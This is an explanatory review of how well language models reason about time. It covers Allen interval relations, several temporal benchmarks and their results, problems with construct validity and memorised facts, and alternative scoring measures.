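| before | after | all 13 |

There are 169 ways to combine two of the 13 relations, one between intervals A and B and one between B and C. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues count 97 that leave only one possible relation between A and C.

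### What makes a set of relations consistent

A set of relations is consistent if intervals on a timeline can satisfy all of them at once. "A before B" and "B before A" are inconsistent. So are "A meets B", "B meets C" and "A meets C", although any two of the three can hold together. With three events, there are 2,197 ways to choose a relation for each pair, and only 409 of them are consistent.

A program can check a larger set by turning each relation into statements about starts and ends, then looking for a moment that would have to come before itself. In the example with three "meets", C starts when B ends, so B starts before C. But A meets both B and C, so they both start when A ends. The start of B would therefore have to come before itself. When every pair has exactly one relation, this check is fast and finds every contradiction.

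The problem is harder when some pairs of intervals have a list of possible relations. Allen's method uses composition to eliminate impossible relations from each list and repeats this until nothing changes, but it can miss contradictions. No known method is both fast and correct in every case.

### Tests on artificial problems

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tests 32 language models on 1,806 questions about nine systems of relations, three for time and six for space. Of the questions, 195 are about Allen relations: 169 on composition, 13 on inverses, and 13 on which relations could come next if an interval moved or stretched (for instance, "before" can turn into "meets"). An answer is counted as correct only if it lists every correct relation and no others.

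GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort answered 193, 193 and 192 of the 195 Allen questions correctly in three runs. One of its seven errors was about composition. It averaged 92% across all nine systems of relations, and more than four-fifths of its errors came from one spatial system with 22 relations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released about two years earlier, scored 6%. Working through the problem seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.1, which averaged 24 tokens per question, scored 22%, while GPT-5 averaged 4,149 and scored 90%.

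When Cohn and Blackwell replaced the names of Allen's relations with made-up words, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 generally changed little. Researchers have published Allen's composition table many times, so models may have been trained on it, but memorizing the table under its usual names can't fully explain o1's accuracy.

A single composition is the easiest case. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains with TRACEBench, a set of 1,200 yes-no questions. Each question lists facts such as "A after C, B during C" and asks about a relation that follows from them but is not listed. The difficulty score is the number of events to the power of 1.75, multiplied by the average weight of the stated relations, where "before" has a weight of 1 and "overlaps" a weight of 2. The levels run from 10, with three events and two facts, to 185,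 with 16 events and about 60 facts.

Models couldn't use tools and had to write out their steps so that a program could check each one. The main score counts only correct answers in which every step was valid. The last column of the table also includes correct answers with a faulty step. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Valid reasoning, all levels | Valid reasoning, level 185 | Correct answer, level 185 |
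|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 75.5 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 29.5 | 53.0 |

Models start to fail at different levels. GPT-5-mini fell from 93.5% at level 10 to 72.5% at level 185, while a model with 7 billion parameters had already dropped to 8.0% at level 80, which has ten events. DeepSeek-R1 fell at the top level mostly because 74 of its 200 answers exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Of the 126 answers it finished, 121 were correct with every step valid.

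Zhou and colleagues' term for a correct answer with a faulty step, "spurious guess", is too harsh, because their program also rejects a step that is true but vaguer than it could be, such as "A is before or meets B" when the facts imply "before". Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore reason better than its 75.5% suggests. However, its 97.5% may overstate its ability. The pool of possible questions contains 12 with the answer "no" for each one with the answer "yes", so unless the researchers balanced their sample, a model could score well by usually answering "no".

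*ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) tests all 13 relations using real events with dates. For example, it states that the fourth cholera pandemic lasted from 1863 to 1875 and the Second World War from 1939 to 1945, then asks whether the pandemic came before the war. GPT-4o answered 87% of these true-or-false questions correctly, but only 78% when "Event A" and "Event B" replaced the names, so it may have relied partly on memorized facts about the events. It scored lowest, 69%, on recognizing that two events had the same start and end.

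### 360 stories with every pair of events labelled

These tests state the relations or the dates, but in a story a model first has to find them. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 English stories, most of them personal narratives set in Bangladesh, and assigned an Allen relation to every pair of selected events. Each story has between 8 and 78 events, with a median of 17, for a total of 101,880 pairs. Only 22 stories mention a year or a day of the month.

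Five models received each story, a list of its events and definitions of the relations. They had to fill in a table with one row and one column per event, which takes 272 labels for a story with 17 events and 6,006 for one with 78. Each pair of events appears twice, once in each direction, so the researchers could check whether a model's two answers agreed. Only one direction counts towards the score.

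| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Pairs answered (%) | Accuracy, answered pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 45.2 | 60.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 35.0 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 32.8 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 20.2 | 34.5 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 60.7 | 100 | 60.7 |

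No model was as accurate as always answering "before", which is the correct label for 60.7% of pairs. But that strategy misses all of the other 12 relations, so its macro-F1 is only 0.058. Every model except Mistral-Nemo had a higher macro-F1.

The rarer relations account for part of the low macro-F1 scores. When the researchers merged the 13 relations into four groups (before, after, equal, and any other overlap or contact), the DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.270 to 0.496.

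### Rows of the wrong length

The models left many pairs unanswered, mainly because they wrote rows with too many or too few labels. The scoring program threw out any row of the wrong length because its labels couldn't be reliably matched to events. This affected 18.3% of the DeepSeek model's rows and 33.0% of GPT-6-Luna's. More than three-quarters of the DeepSeek model's discarded rows were just one label too long or too short.

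The models answered a much smaller share of event pairs in long stories. The DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini models each answered at least 96.8% of pairs in stories with 8 to 15 events, but only 33.6%, 9.9% and 31.0%, respectively, in stories with more than 40. The 33 stories of that length contain 39.5% of all pairs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events. On average, the DeepSeek model answered 85.4% of the pairs in a story.

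After seeing these results, Sakhawat and colleagues wrote a second program that recovers part of a bad row by reading it from both ends. Suppose the first row of a five-event story should be a dash followed by "before, before, before, meets", but the model writes one "before" too many. The fifth event's label is then "before" counting from the left but "meets" counting from the right. Both counts give "before" for the second, third and fourth events, so the program keeps those labels and leaves the fifth blank. It then fills blanks, where it can, from the model's answer for the same pair in the other direction.

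With this program, the share of pairs answered rose from 60.0% to 83.6% for the DeepSeek model and from 48.1% to 87.0% for GPT-6-Luna. The DeepSeek model was now 2.3 points more accurate than always answering "before", a difference that could be due to chance, and its macro-F1 rose only to 0.301. Format problems therefore explain most of the accuracy gap, but not most of the difficulty with the rarer relations.

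Accuracy on answered pairs better shows how well the models understood the stories, although it favours short stories. On the 22,665 pairs that every model except Mistral-Nemo answered, the DeepSeek model was right 80.5% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 78.6%, compared with 61.5% for always answering "before".

### Overlaps, flashbacks and the number of events

Partial overlaps were the hardest relations. No model had an F1 above 0.07 for "overlaps" or "overlapped by", while the DeepSeek model reached 0.65 for "before" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". It labelled 24% of the overlaps "before". "Overlaps" and "before" differ only in whether the first event was still going on when the second began, and stories often don't state when an event ended. In most wrong answers, the models got this comparison wrong.

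Some of these pairs may have no clear answer, as with the snow and the transport disruption in TORQUE. The instructions required models to choose the most plausible relation when the story left it unclear, so a reasonable choice could still be marked wrong.

**Flashbacks** also caused many errors. In an example from the study, the reader learns late in a story that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", which was before an interview described much earlier in the text. A model can get this wrong by assuming that events happened in the order the story tells them, or in the order of the event list, which mostly follows the story. When at most one of these orders was misleading, the DeepSeek model correctly answered 91% to 92% of the "before" and "after" pairs it attempted. When both were misleading, it got 73.9% right and GPT-6-Luna got 71.1%. The Gemini model did badly whenever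 the list was misleading, even if the story told the events in order.

The analysis described earlier found no significant effect of order of mention because it controlled for the correct relation, which hides the effect. The study scores pairs in list order, so the correct answer is "after" exactly when the list puts the later event first. Without the control, the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models were significantly less accurate when both the list order and the story order were misleading, but GPT-6-Luna was not. The DeepSeek model did well when only one order was misleading, so shuffling the list might have prevented some errors.

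Flashbacks are also hard for video models. *NEST* (2026) reports that five of seven models scored an F1 of 0 on relations involving flashbacks, and the best scored 28.6%.

In an analysis that included both the number of events and the number of words, only the number of events clearly predicted performance. The DeepSeek model's macro-F1 fell from 0.494 in stories with 8 to 15 events to 0.132 in those with more than 40. Missing rows explain much of this drop, but the model's accuracy on answered pairs also fell, from 82.3% to 68.6%. Stories with more events also tend to have more complicated plots, so the size of the table may not be the only cause.

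### Consistent answers can be wrong

Someone could label the events of a story consistently without understanding it, by listing them in any order and labeling each one "before" all those further down the list. The labels wouldn't contradict each other even if the order were completely wrong.

The DeepSeek model was almost perfectly consistent, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When it labelled a pair in both directions, the two labels contradicted each other 0.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the Qwen model. Among the stories for which it labelled every scored pair, 87.6% of the timelines had no contradictions.

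Sakhawat and colleagues also used a solver, a program that searches for a consistent timeline while keeping as many of the model's answers as possible. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on all pairs from 45.2% to 59.1%, almost entirely by filling in pairs the model had left blank. On pairs the model had answered, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Filling every blank with "before" raised accuracy on all pairs further, to 70.2%.

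### Reading or combining

On average, 88.7% of the relations in a story follow from two others by a single composition. Sakhawat and colleagues predicted that models would often get two such relations right but fail to combine them. They found this in only 4.4% of the DeepSeek model's errors on pairs at least two sentences apart, and in at most 2.8% of the other models' errors. When a model got a pair right, it had usually also got right two relations that together imply the answer. They conclude that the main problem is reading relations from the text.

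This is convincing for the DeepSeek model. GPT-5.2's near-perfect results on composition in QSTRBench also suggest that combining relations is not the main obstacle for a good model. A model that misplaces one event and reasons correctly from there will get several of that event's relations wrong. In stories with at least five errors, the event with the most errors was involved in 31.2% of the story's errors on average.

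The conclusion is less secure for weaker models. The researchers counted only cases in which a model got both of the other relations right, so they missed failures to combine relations when one of them was wrong. Of the Qwen model's answers, 21.3% contradicted a relation that followed from two of its other answers, compared with 0.9% for the DeepSeek model. The Qwen model evidently had trouble combining relations as well as reading them.

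### Errors in the reference labels

The annotators also made mistakes in composition. The reference labels for 32 of the 360 stories are inconsistent, and every contradiction has the form "A meets B, B meets C, A meets C", where the last relation should be "before". A model that correctly answered "before" lost a point.

There may be more errors of this kind. On 665 pairs, at least four of the five models gave the same label, and it differed from the reference. Most often, they gave "before" where the reference has "meets". The models might share a bias towards "before", so their agreement doesn't prove the reference wrong. The main results don't depend on "meets". When the researchers merged "meets" with "before" and "met by" with "after", the ranking stayed the same and the DeepSeek model's macro-F1 rose only to 0.283.

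The study has no human score, and the researchers haven't measured how often different annotators would choose the same labels, so a macro-F1 of 0.270 doesn't show how far models are from human performance. The researchers used only one prompt, one output format and one run per model. Asking for both directions doubled the length of the tables, which gave models more chances to miscount.

The models are small or inexpensive, and the experiment cost $8.84. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, especially because much of the loss came from miscounting labels.

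### Building a timeline first

If reading is the main problem, it might help to have a model write out a timeline before it labels any pairs. Sakhawat and colleagues recommend this approach but didn't test it. They cite *Narrative-of-Thought* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2024), which has a model write a short story in chronological order and then sort the events. This method raised the average F1 of the small model Llama 3 8B from 24.7 to 42.2, close to GPT-3.5's 45.7. But the test gives the model a goal and an unordered list of events without a passage, so it measures knowledge of how things usually happen. That knowledge could mislead a model when a story has a flashback or an unusual order of events.

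Bazaga, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Over Time*, do provide a text, although their questions are mostly about dated facts. Their method, TISER, has four stages:

1. The model reasons about the question.
2. It lists the relevant events in order.
3. It checks its reasoning against this timeline and corrects it, repeating the last two stages if necessary.
4. It answers.

Prompting alone raised the average exact match only slightly, from 78.5% to 81.8% for GPT-4o and from 52.3% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. After training on examples of all four stages, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.1%, compared with 55.4% after ordinary training on the same datasets. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the timeline from that of the reasoning and checking. *AdapTime* (2026) uses a similar prompt and reports that four wordings of it scored within about a point of one another.

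*Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) contains the closest test to the 360 stories. GPT-4o labelled every pair of events in a news text, with or without first describing the timeline in ordinary prose. The table shows F1 on three datasets. OmniTemp is a new set of 30 news summaries. NT-6 has labels for all pairs of the selected events in news articles, while MATRES has labels only for pairs in the same or neighbouring sentences. The last column gives the average number of contradictions per OmniTemp text.

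| Method | OmniTemp | NT-6 | MATRES | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair separately | 67.2 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 29 |
| All pairs at once | 62.3 | 48.4 | 59.0 | 10 |
| Timeline, then all pairs | 68.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 7 |
| Five runs with a timeline, majority vote | 72.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 9 |
| Five runs with a timeline, made consistent | 74.5 | 58.4 | 63.0 | 0 |

Writing the timeline first improved F1 by 6.2 points on OmniTemp and 3.8 on NT-6, but not on MATRES. A timeline probably helps most with pairs of events that are far apart in the text, and MATRES has no such pairs.

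Making the answers consistent helped here, although it had hardly changed the accuracy of answered pairs in the 360 stories. A likely reason is that Eirew and colleagues ran the model five times. If the model chose "before" four times for one pair and split three to two on another, a solver can resolve a contradiction by changing the less certain label. With only one answer per pair, the solver has little basis for choosing which label to change.

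Their tests were also easier. The OmniTemp texts have at most 18 labelled events each, and performance on other datasets fell as the number of events grew. OmniTemp also compares only the start times of events, which avoids the partial overlaps that were hardest in the 360 stories.

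## What scores on temporal benchmarks measure

A test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A model that correctly says there are 12 days between 20 February and 3 March 2024 may have counted them or may have seen the question before. If its answer is marked wrong, it may have forgotten the leap year, or it may have written "twelve" when the scoring program accepted only "12".

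In a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that many lacked a clear link between the named ability and what the questions require. Abbood and colleagues cite this review in an October 2026 study that tests a common division in temporal benchmarks. The division is between "arithmetic" questions, which involve calculations with dates and durations, and "semantic" questions, which involve relations such as "before" and "after".

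### Training on one test and scoring on another

If temporal arithmetic is a single ability, training on one benchmark's arithmetic questions should raise scores on another's. Training on mathematics does carry over from one mathematics test to another.

The researchers used nine datasets but could split only TRAM and Test of Time into the two kinds. They trained six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models (3 to 12 billion parameters) on one part at a time, using reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct answer. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

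| Trained on | TRAM arithmetic | TRAM semantic | Test of Time arithmetic | Test of Time semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM semantic | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Test of Time arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Test of Time semantic | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

All six models improved on whichever part they had trained on, by 6.8 to 23.1 points on average. Their scores on the corresponding part of the other benchmark changed by only −3.2 to +1.1 points.

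The one large gain elsewhere was within TRAM, where training on arithmetic raised the semantic score by 11.1 points. After inspecting the answers, Abbood and colleagues attribute this mostly to formatting. Both parts of TRAM use the same prompt and require the answer as a letter in a set phrase, such as "The final answer is (B)". The scoring program doesn't recognize other phrasings, so a model that learns the phrase from arithmetic questions also recovers points on semantic ones. The two parts of Test of Time have different answer formats, and training on either part raised the score on the other by less than 1.5 points.

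Formatting probably also inflated the gains on the parts used for training. Before training, the weakest model scored 10% on TRAM's semantic part, which is worse than guessing, so the scoring program probably failed to parse most of its answers. The average gain from training on that part was 15.2 points, but the median was 5.0.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers. Scores on the part used for training fell by 12.9 to 26.0 points, and the losses spread further than the gains had. Like the gains, the losses didn't follow the division between arithmetic and semantics. Models trained to fail at Test of Time's arithmetic lost 10.1 points on TRAM's arithmetic and 12.3 on Test of Time's semantic questions.

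### What the questions demand

Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate questions from all nine datasets on 18 demands, including attention, verbal comprehension, quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and five kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to "5 or more". In Test of Time, more semantic questions than arithmetic ones were rated at least 3 for quantitative reasoning (679 versus 41), partly because some "semantic" questions ask how long something lasted. Few questions in any dataset relied mainly on quantitative or logical reasoning. Of 8,530 training questions, quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand in 15 and logical reasoning in one.

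The researchers then trained the models on six selections of questions, chosen by how much quantitative and logical reasoning they required, and measured how each ability changed. An ability score is roughly the highest level of a demand that a model can handle. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' results for individual models.

| Average gain in ability | All six models | Two Llama models | Other four models |
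|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Abbood and colleagues conclude that scores on temporal benchmarks mostly reflect recall of how time typically works. The first column supports this, since knowledge scores improved more than scores for either kind of reasoning, even when they had selected questions for reasoning. But most of the difference comes from the two Llama models, which started with much lower knowledge scores. In the other four models, logical reasoning improved slightly more than either kind of knowledge. It's also unlikely that 400 training steps on questions about time taught a model much social science. The Llama models may have become better at giving answers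 they had already learned in a form the program could read.

Another experiment tested whether better general reasoning would help. The researchers trained the models on 428 hard questions from chemistry, mathematics, logic puzzles and exams, none of them about time. These questions had an average reasoning rating of 4.13, compared with 1.57 for the temporal questions. Both reasoning abilities rose by 0.15, more than any other ability, but accuracy on temporal questions fell by an average of 0.06 points. This suggests that reasoning wasn't what held these models back. However, a rise of 0.15 is small, and less than the temporal training had produced in logical reasoning, so the experiment can't show what a large improvement would do.

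### How far these findings reach

GPT-4o's ratings are questionable, particularly for everyday knowledge. It rated this demand 1.96 on average, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, used as a check, averaged 0.36. GPT-4o seems to have rated how specialized the topic was, even when the prompt supplied the facts. The main pattern held with Gemini's ratings, as knowledge of social sciences usually improved most and reasoning barely improved. These figures are also averages over the six models, so the Llama models may again account for much of the pattern.

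The models are small, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode to make them comparable with the others. Reasoning at length made a very large difference on questions about Allen relations, so the limits of a small model that answers without it may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

A more basic problem is that the transfer test uses only two benchmarks. Test of Time's semantic questions require searching through up to several hundred dated facts, while some of TRAM's require judging whether one sentence follows from another. Practice at one might not help with the other even if both depend on understanding "before". The results are good evidence that "arithmetic" and "semantic" are poor names for abilities, but they don't rule out that some skill with time carries over.

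Some of what a model learns from one benchmark's arithmetic questions may carry over to another's. In a run with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, training on TRAM's arithmetic raised its score on Test of Time's arithmetic by 3.7 points, almost as much as the 3.9 points it gained on TRAM's arithmetic. Its score on Test of Time's semantic questions rose by only 1.9 points. But this was a single model, and 3.7 points is about 17 of 462 questions.

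### Remembered facts

Many temporal benchmarks use facts from Wikipedia, which models have read. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024), in *UnSeenTimeQA*, tested how much this matters by giving GPT-4 questions from three such benchmarks under four conditions:

- **No passage.** The model has to answer from memory.
- **Original passage.** The text contains the answer, for example that Lionel Messi played for FC Barcelona in 2010.
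- **Changed answer.** The passage now has Messi playing for the invented "FC Aftermath", which becomes the correct answer.
- **Changed answer and name.** Messi also becomes "Teo Tsiuri", in both the passage and the question.

| Correct answers, % | No passage | Original passage | Changed answer | Changed answer and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | 41.5 | 72.5 | 54.0 | 41.5 |
| TempReason | 37.5 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 34.5 |
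| MenatQA | 37.0 | 77.5 | 55.0 | 42.0 |

GPT-4 could answer about two in five questions without a passage, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the passage. In the last column, though, its correct answers must come almost entirely from the passage, because it has no memorized facts about Teo Tsiuri. Uddin and colleagues take the similarity between the first and last columns as a sign that GPT-4 relies on memorized facts even when it has a passage, but the similarity doesn't support that conclusion.

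The drop in the third column looks like the result of a conflict between the text and what the model already knew. If so, changing the name should have removed the conflict and raised the scores, but they fell by about 13 points on TimeQA and MenatQA and hardly changed on TempReason. The substitutions may have caused part of this. The software replaced only exact matches, so a passage could introduce Teo Tsiuri and later call him "Messi". Uddin and colleagues checked by hand and judged such cases negligible, but the pattern of scores suggests otherwise. Counting how often the model gave the real-world answer instead of the one in the passage would test for a conflict more directly.

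Questions designed to postdate models' training data are soon covered by the training data of newer models. Uddin and colleagues took questions from three such benchmarks, with answers as of 2023, and gave them to two versions of GPT-4 without any passage. The version with training data up to December 2023 answered at least twice as many correctly as the one whose data ended in September 2021. As with leaks in forecasting tests, the newer model could have learned the facts without seeing the test itself.

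Some questions hardly depend on time. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, removed the year from 3,000 questions such as "What was Ankara's official aid bill for in 1997?" Without the year, six models still correctly answered between 51% and 60% of the questions they had answered correctly before. Often the other details are enough to identify the event.

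The proposed remedy is UnSeenTimeQA, whose questions are about invented deliveries in which trucks and planes carry packages between numbered locations. A model has to work out where a package is at a certain time, or where it would be if one drive took 66 minutes longer. The passage gives start and end times at the easy level, start times and durations at the medium level, and only durations at the two hard levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

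| | Easy | Medium | Hard, one event at a time | Hard, some events at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 92.9 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.4 | 61.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| Human (15 questions per level) | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 84.4 |

The remedy excludes remembered facts, and GPT-4o's results at the first two levels show that it could keep track of stated times without them. It did much worse when it had to add up durations itself. In 70% of the errors analysed at the last level, it treated simultaneous events, such as loading two packages into a truck, as sequential. These are 2024 models, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

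A model can still be trained for a benchmark that uses invented facts. Test of Time also uses invented entities, and Abbood and colleagues' models gained about seven points from training on either part of it, with almost no benefit elsewhere. UnSeenTimeQA's public generator can produce unlimited training questions, and the published set uses only ten delivery scenarios.

Researchers who use real events can first check a model's knowledge of them. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes a test that asks a model about each event, drops any it can't answer questions about, and then has it put the rest in order. This keeps missing knowledge from being counted as poor reasoning, but the model may still have memorized the order.

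### Reworded questions and altered stories

A model that understands "before" should change its answer when "after" replaces it. TORQUE's contrast questions test this, and *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) tests newer models in a similar way. One of its datasets has 224 pairs of yes-no questions, such as whether a couple married before they moved to Maine and whether they married after they moved there.

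The "inconsistency" score is the share of question pairs with at least one wrong answer. It counts both contradictions, where the model gives the same answer to both questions, and pairs where the model consistently has the order backwards. The accuracy figures can be used to separate the two. The table shows percentages of pairs.

| | Both right | Contradiction | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 80 | 13 | 7 |
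| GPT-4o with the remedy | 92 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, direct answer | 42 | 46 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B with the remedy | 67 | 17 | 16 |

The remedy is a prompt that tells the model to write the opposite question, answer it, and then answer the original while considering both. It removed more than 60% of each model's contradictions. But Llama got the order backwards in slightly more pairs than before, so some of its contradictions may have become consistent mistakes.

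Other methods did almost as well for GPT-4o. With the remedy, 8% of pairs had an error, compared with 11% when several copies of the model debated the answer, a difference of only seven pairs. Kim and Hwang acknowledge that their method helps little when questions involve explicit dates. On TimeQA, GPT-4o mini scored 41.0% with the remedy and 43.3% with step-by-step reasoning alone.

*Temporal Referential Consistency* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) tests whether models give the same answer when a question identifies a moment by a date and when it identifies that moment by an event. "Which employer did Jaroslav Pelikan work for right before January 1949?" has the same answer as the question with "Concordia Seminary" in place of the date, because he started working there then. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, gave matching answers to only 34% to 42% of pairs, depending on the prompt.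 Some mismatches may be trivial, since the measure requires identical wording and would treat "Valparaiso" and "Valparaiso University" as different answers.

Matching answers can also be wrong. With the simplest prompt, the small model Bloomz gave matching answers on 39% of pairs, more than Gemini, but got both questions right in only 0.2%. Bajpai and Chakraborty trained Llama 3.1 8B to link each date to its event and each event to its date, which raised consistency 9.1 points above the best earlier method. However, they trained and tested on the same dataset, and the transfer results give reason to doubt that such a gain would carry over to other datasets.

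Tests that alter the story are harder. *Generic Temporal Reasoning with Differential Analysis and Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tim, whose dentist pulls a rotten tooth. Tim probably scheduled the appointment after the tooth started to hurt, but an added sentence about his regular visits to the dentist makes "before" more likely. Systems have to judge which order such a sentence makes more likely. PatternTime, a specialized model, scored 77% on TRACIE, an ordinary test of event order in stories, but 54% on this test, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 scored 64% on this test.

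Feng and colleagues found that training on these altered stories also improves scores on other temporal tests. Adding the stories to the training data for the language model T5 raised its score from 66.2% to 72.9% on TRACIE, which, like their test, is about events that a story implies but doesn't state. On MATRES, which is based on news, the same addition raised the score only from 81.2% to 81.7%. Skills can therefore transfer between temporal tests, at least when the tests are similar.

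### One year off or a century off

If the right answer is 1912, exact match gives 1913 and 1812 the same score of zero. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) tested six models on 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations, and measured the size of each error. The questions came from Test of Time and from a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

The most common error was being off by exactly one, which accounted for 12% of the errors on Test of Time and 49% on the Wikipedia questions. Some of these answers are arguably correct. Someone born in 1980 may be 39 or 40 during 2020, depending on their birthday, but the reference answer gives only one age.

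The researchers propose two measures from forecasting. The simpler one is a percentage error:

100 × |given − correct| ÷ (given + correct)

If the correct answer is 8 hours, an answer of 9 hours has a percentage error of 6% and an answer of 24 hours has one of 50%. Percentage error therefore reflects occasional huge mistakes, which exact match counts the same as small ones. For example, Llama 3.3 70B answered that the helicopter Ingenuity took 0.057 days to reach Mars, instead of 418. Llama had the best exact-match score of the six models, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest percentage error. Otherwise the two measures ranked the models similarly.

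Percentage errors don't work for calendar dates, because a year's number depends on where the calendar starts. By the formula, 1812 is only 2.7% away from 1912. The other measure therefore divides each error by a typical spread of the correct answers, so a ten-year error counts for more when those answers are close together.

This measure changed the ranking considerably, moving Llama 3.1 8B from last place to second. Abbood and colleagues suggest that training on artificial data distorted the other models' estimates of what is plausible, since only the Llama models had no such training. The formula may be a simpler explanation. As printed, it divides each error by the distance between the correct answer and the average answer, so an error counts for much more when the correct answer is near the average. One model dated the racing driver Jenson Button's first championship to 2018 instead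 of 2009 and received a scaled error of 5.12, which implies a divisor of less than two years. Abbood and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of both measures still need checking, for example against human judgements.

More lenient scoring can also recover correct answers that a program has marked wrong. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a test on company figures in which rescoring the same answers with a numerical tolerance raised F1 from 0.162 to 0.221. In one run, 20 of the 46 answers marked wrong contained the complete correct answer. But tolerance can credit wrong answers in a test like this, where the same figure appears for 16 different dates. If two quarters have similar values, a model that picks the wrong quarter may still be marked correct.
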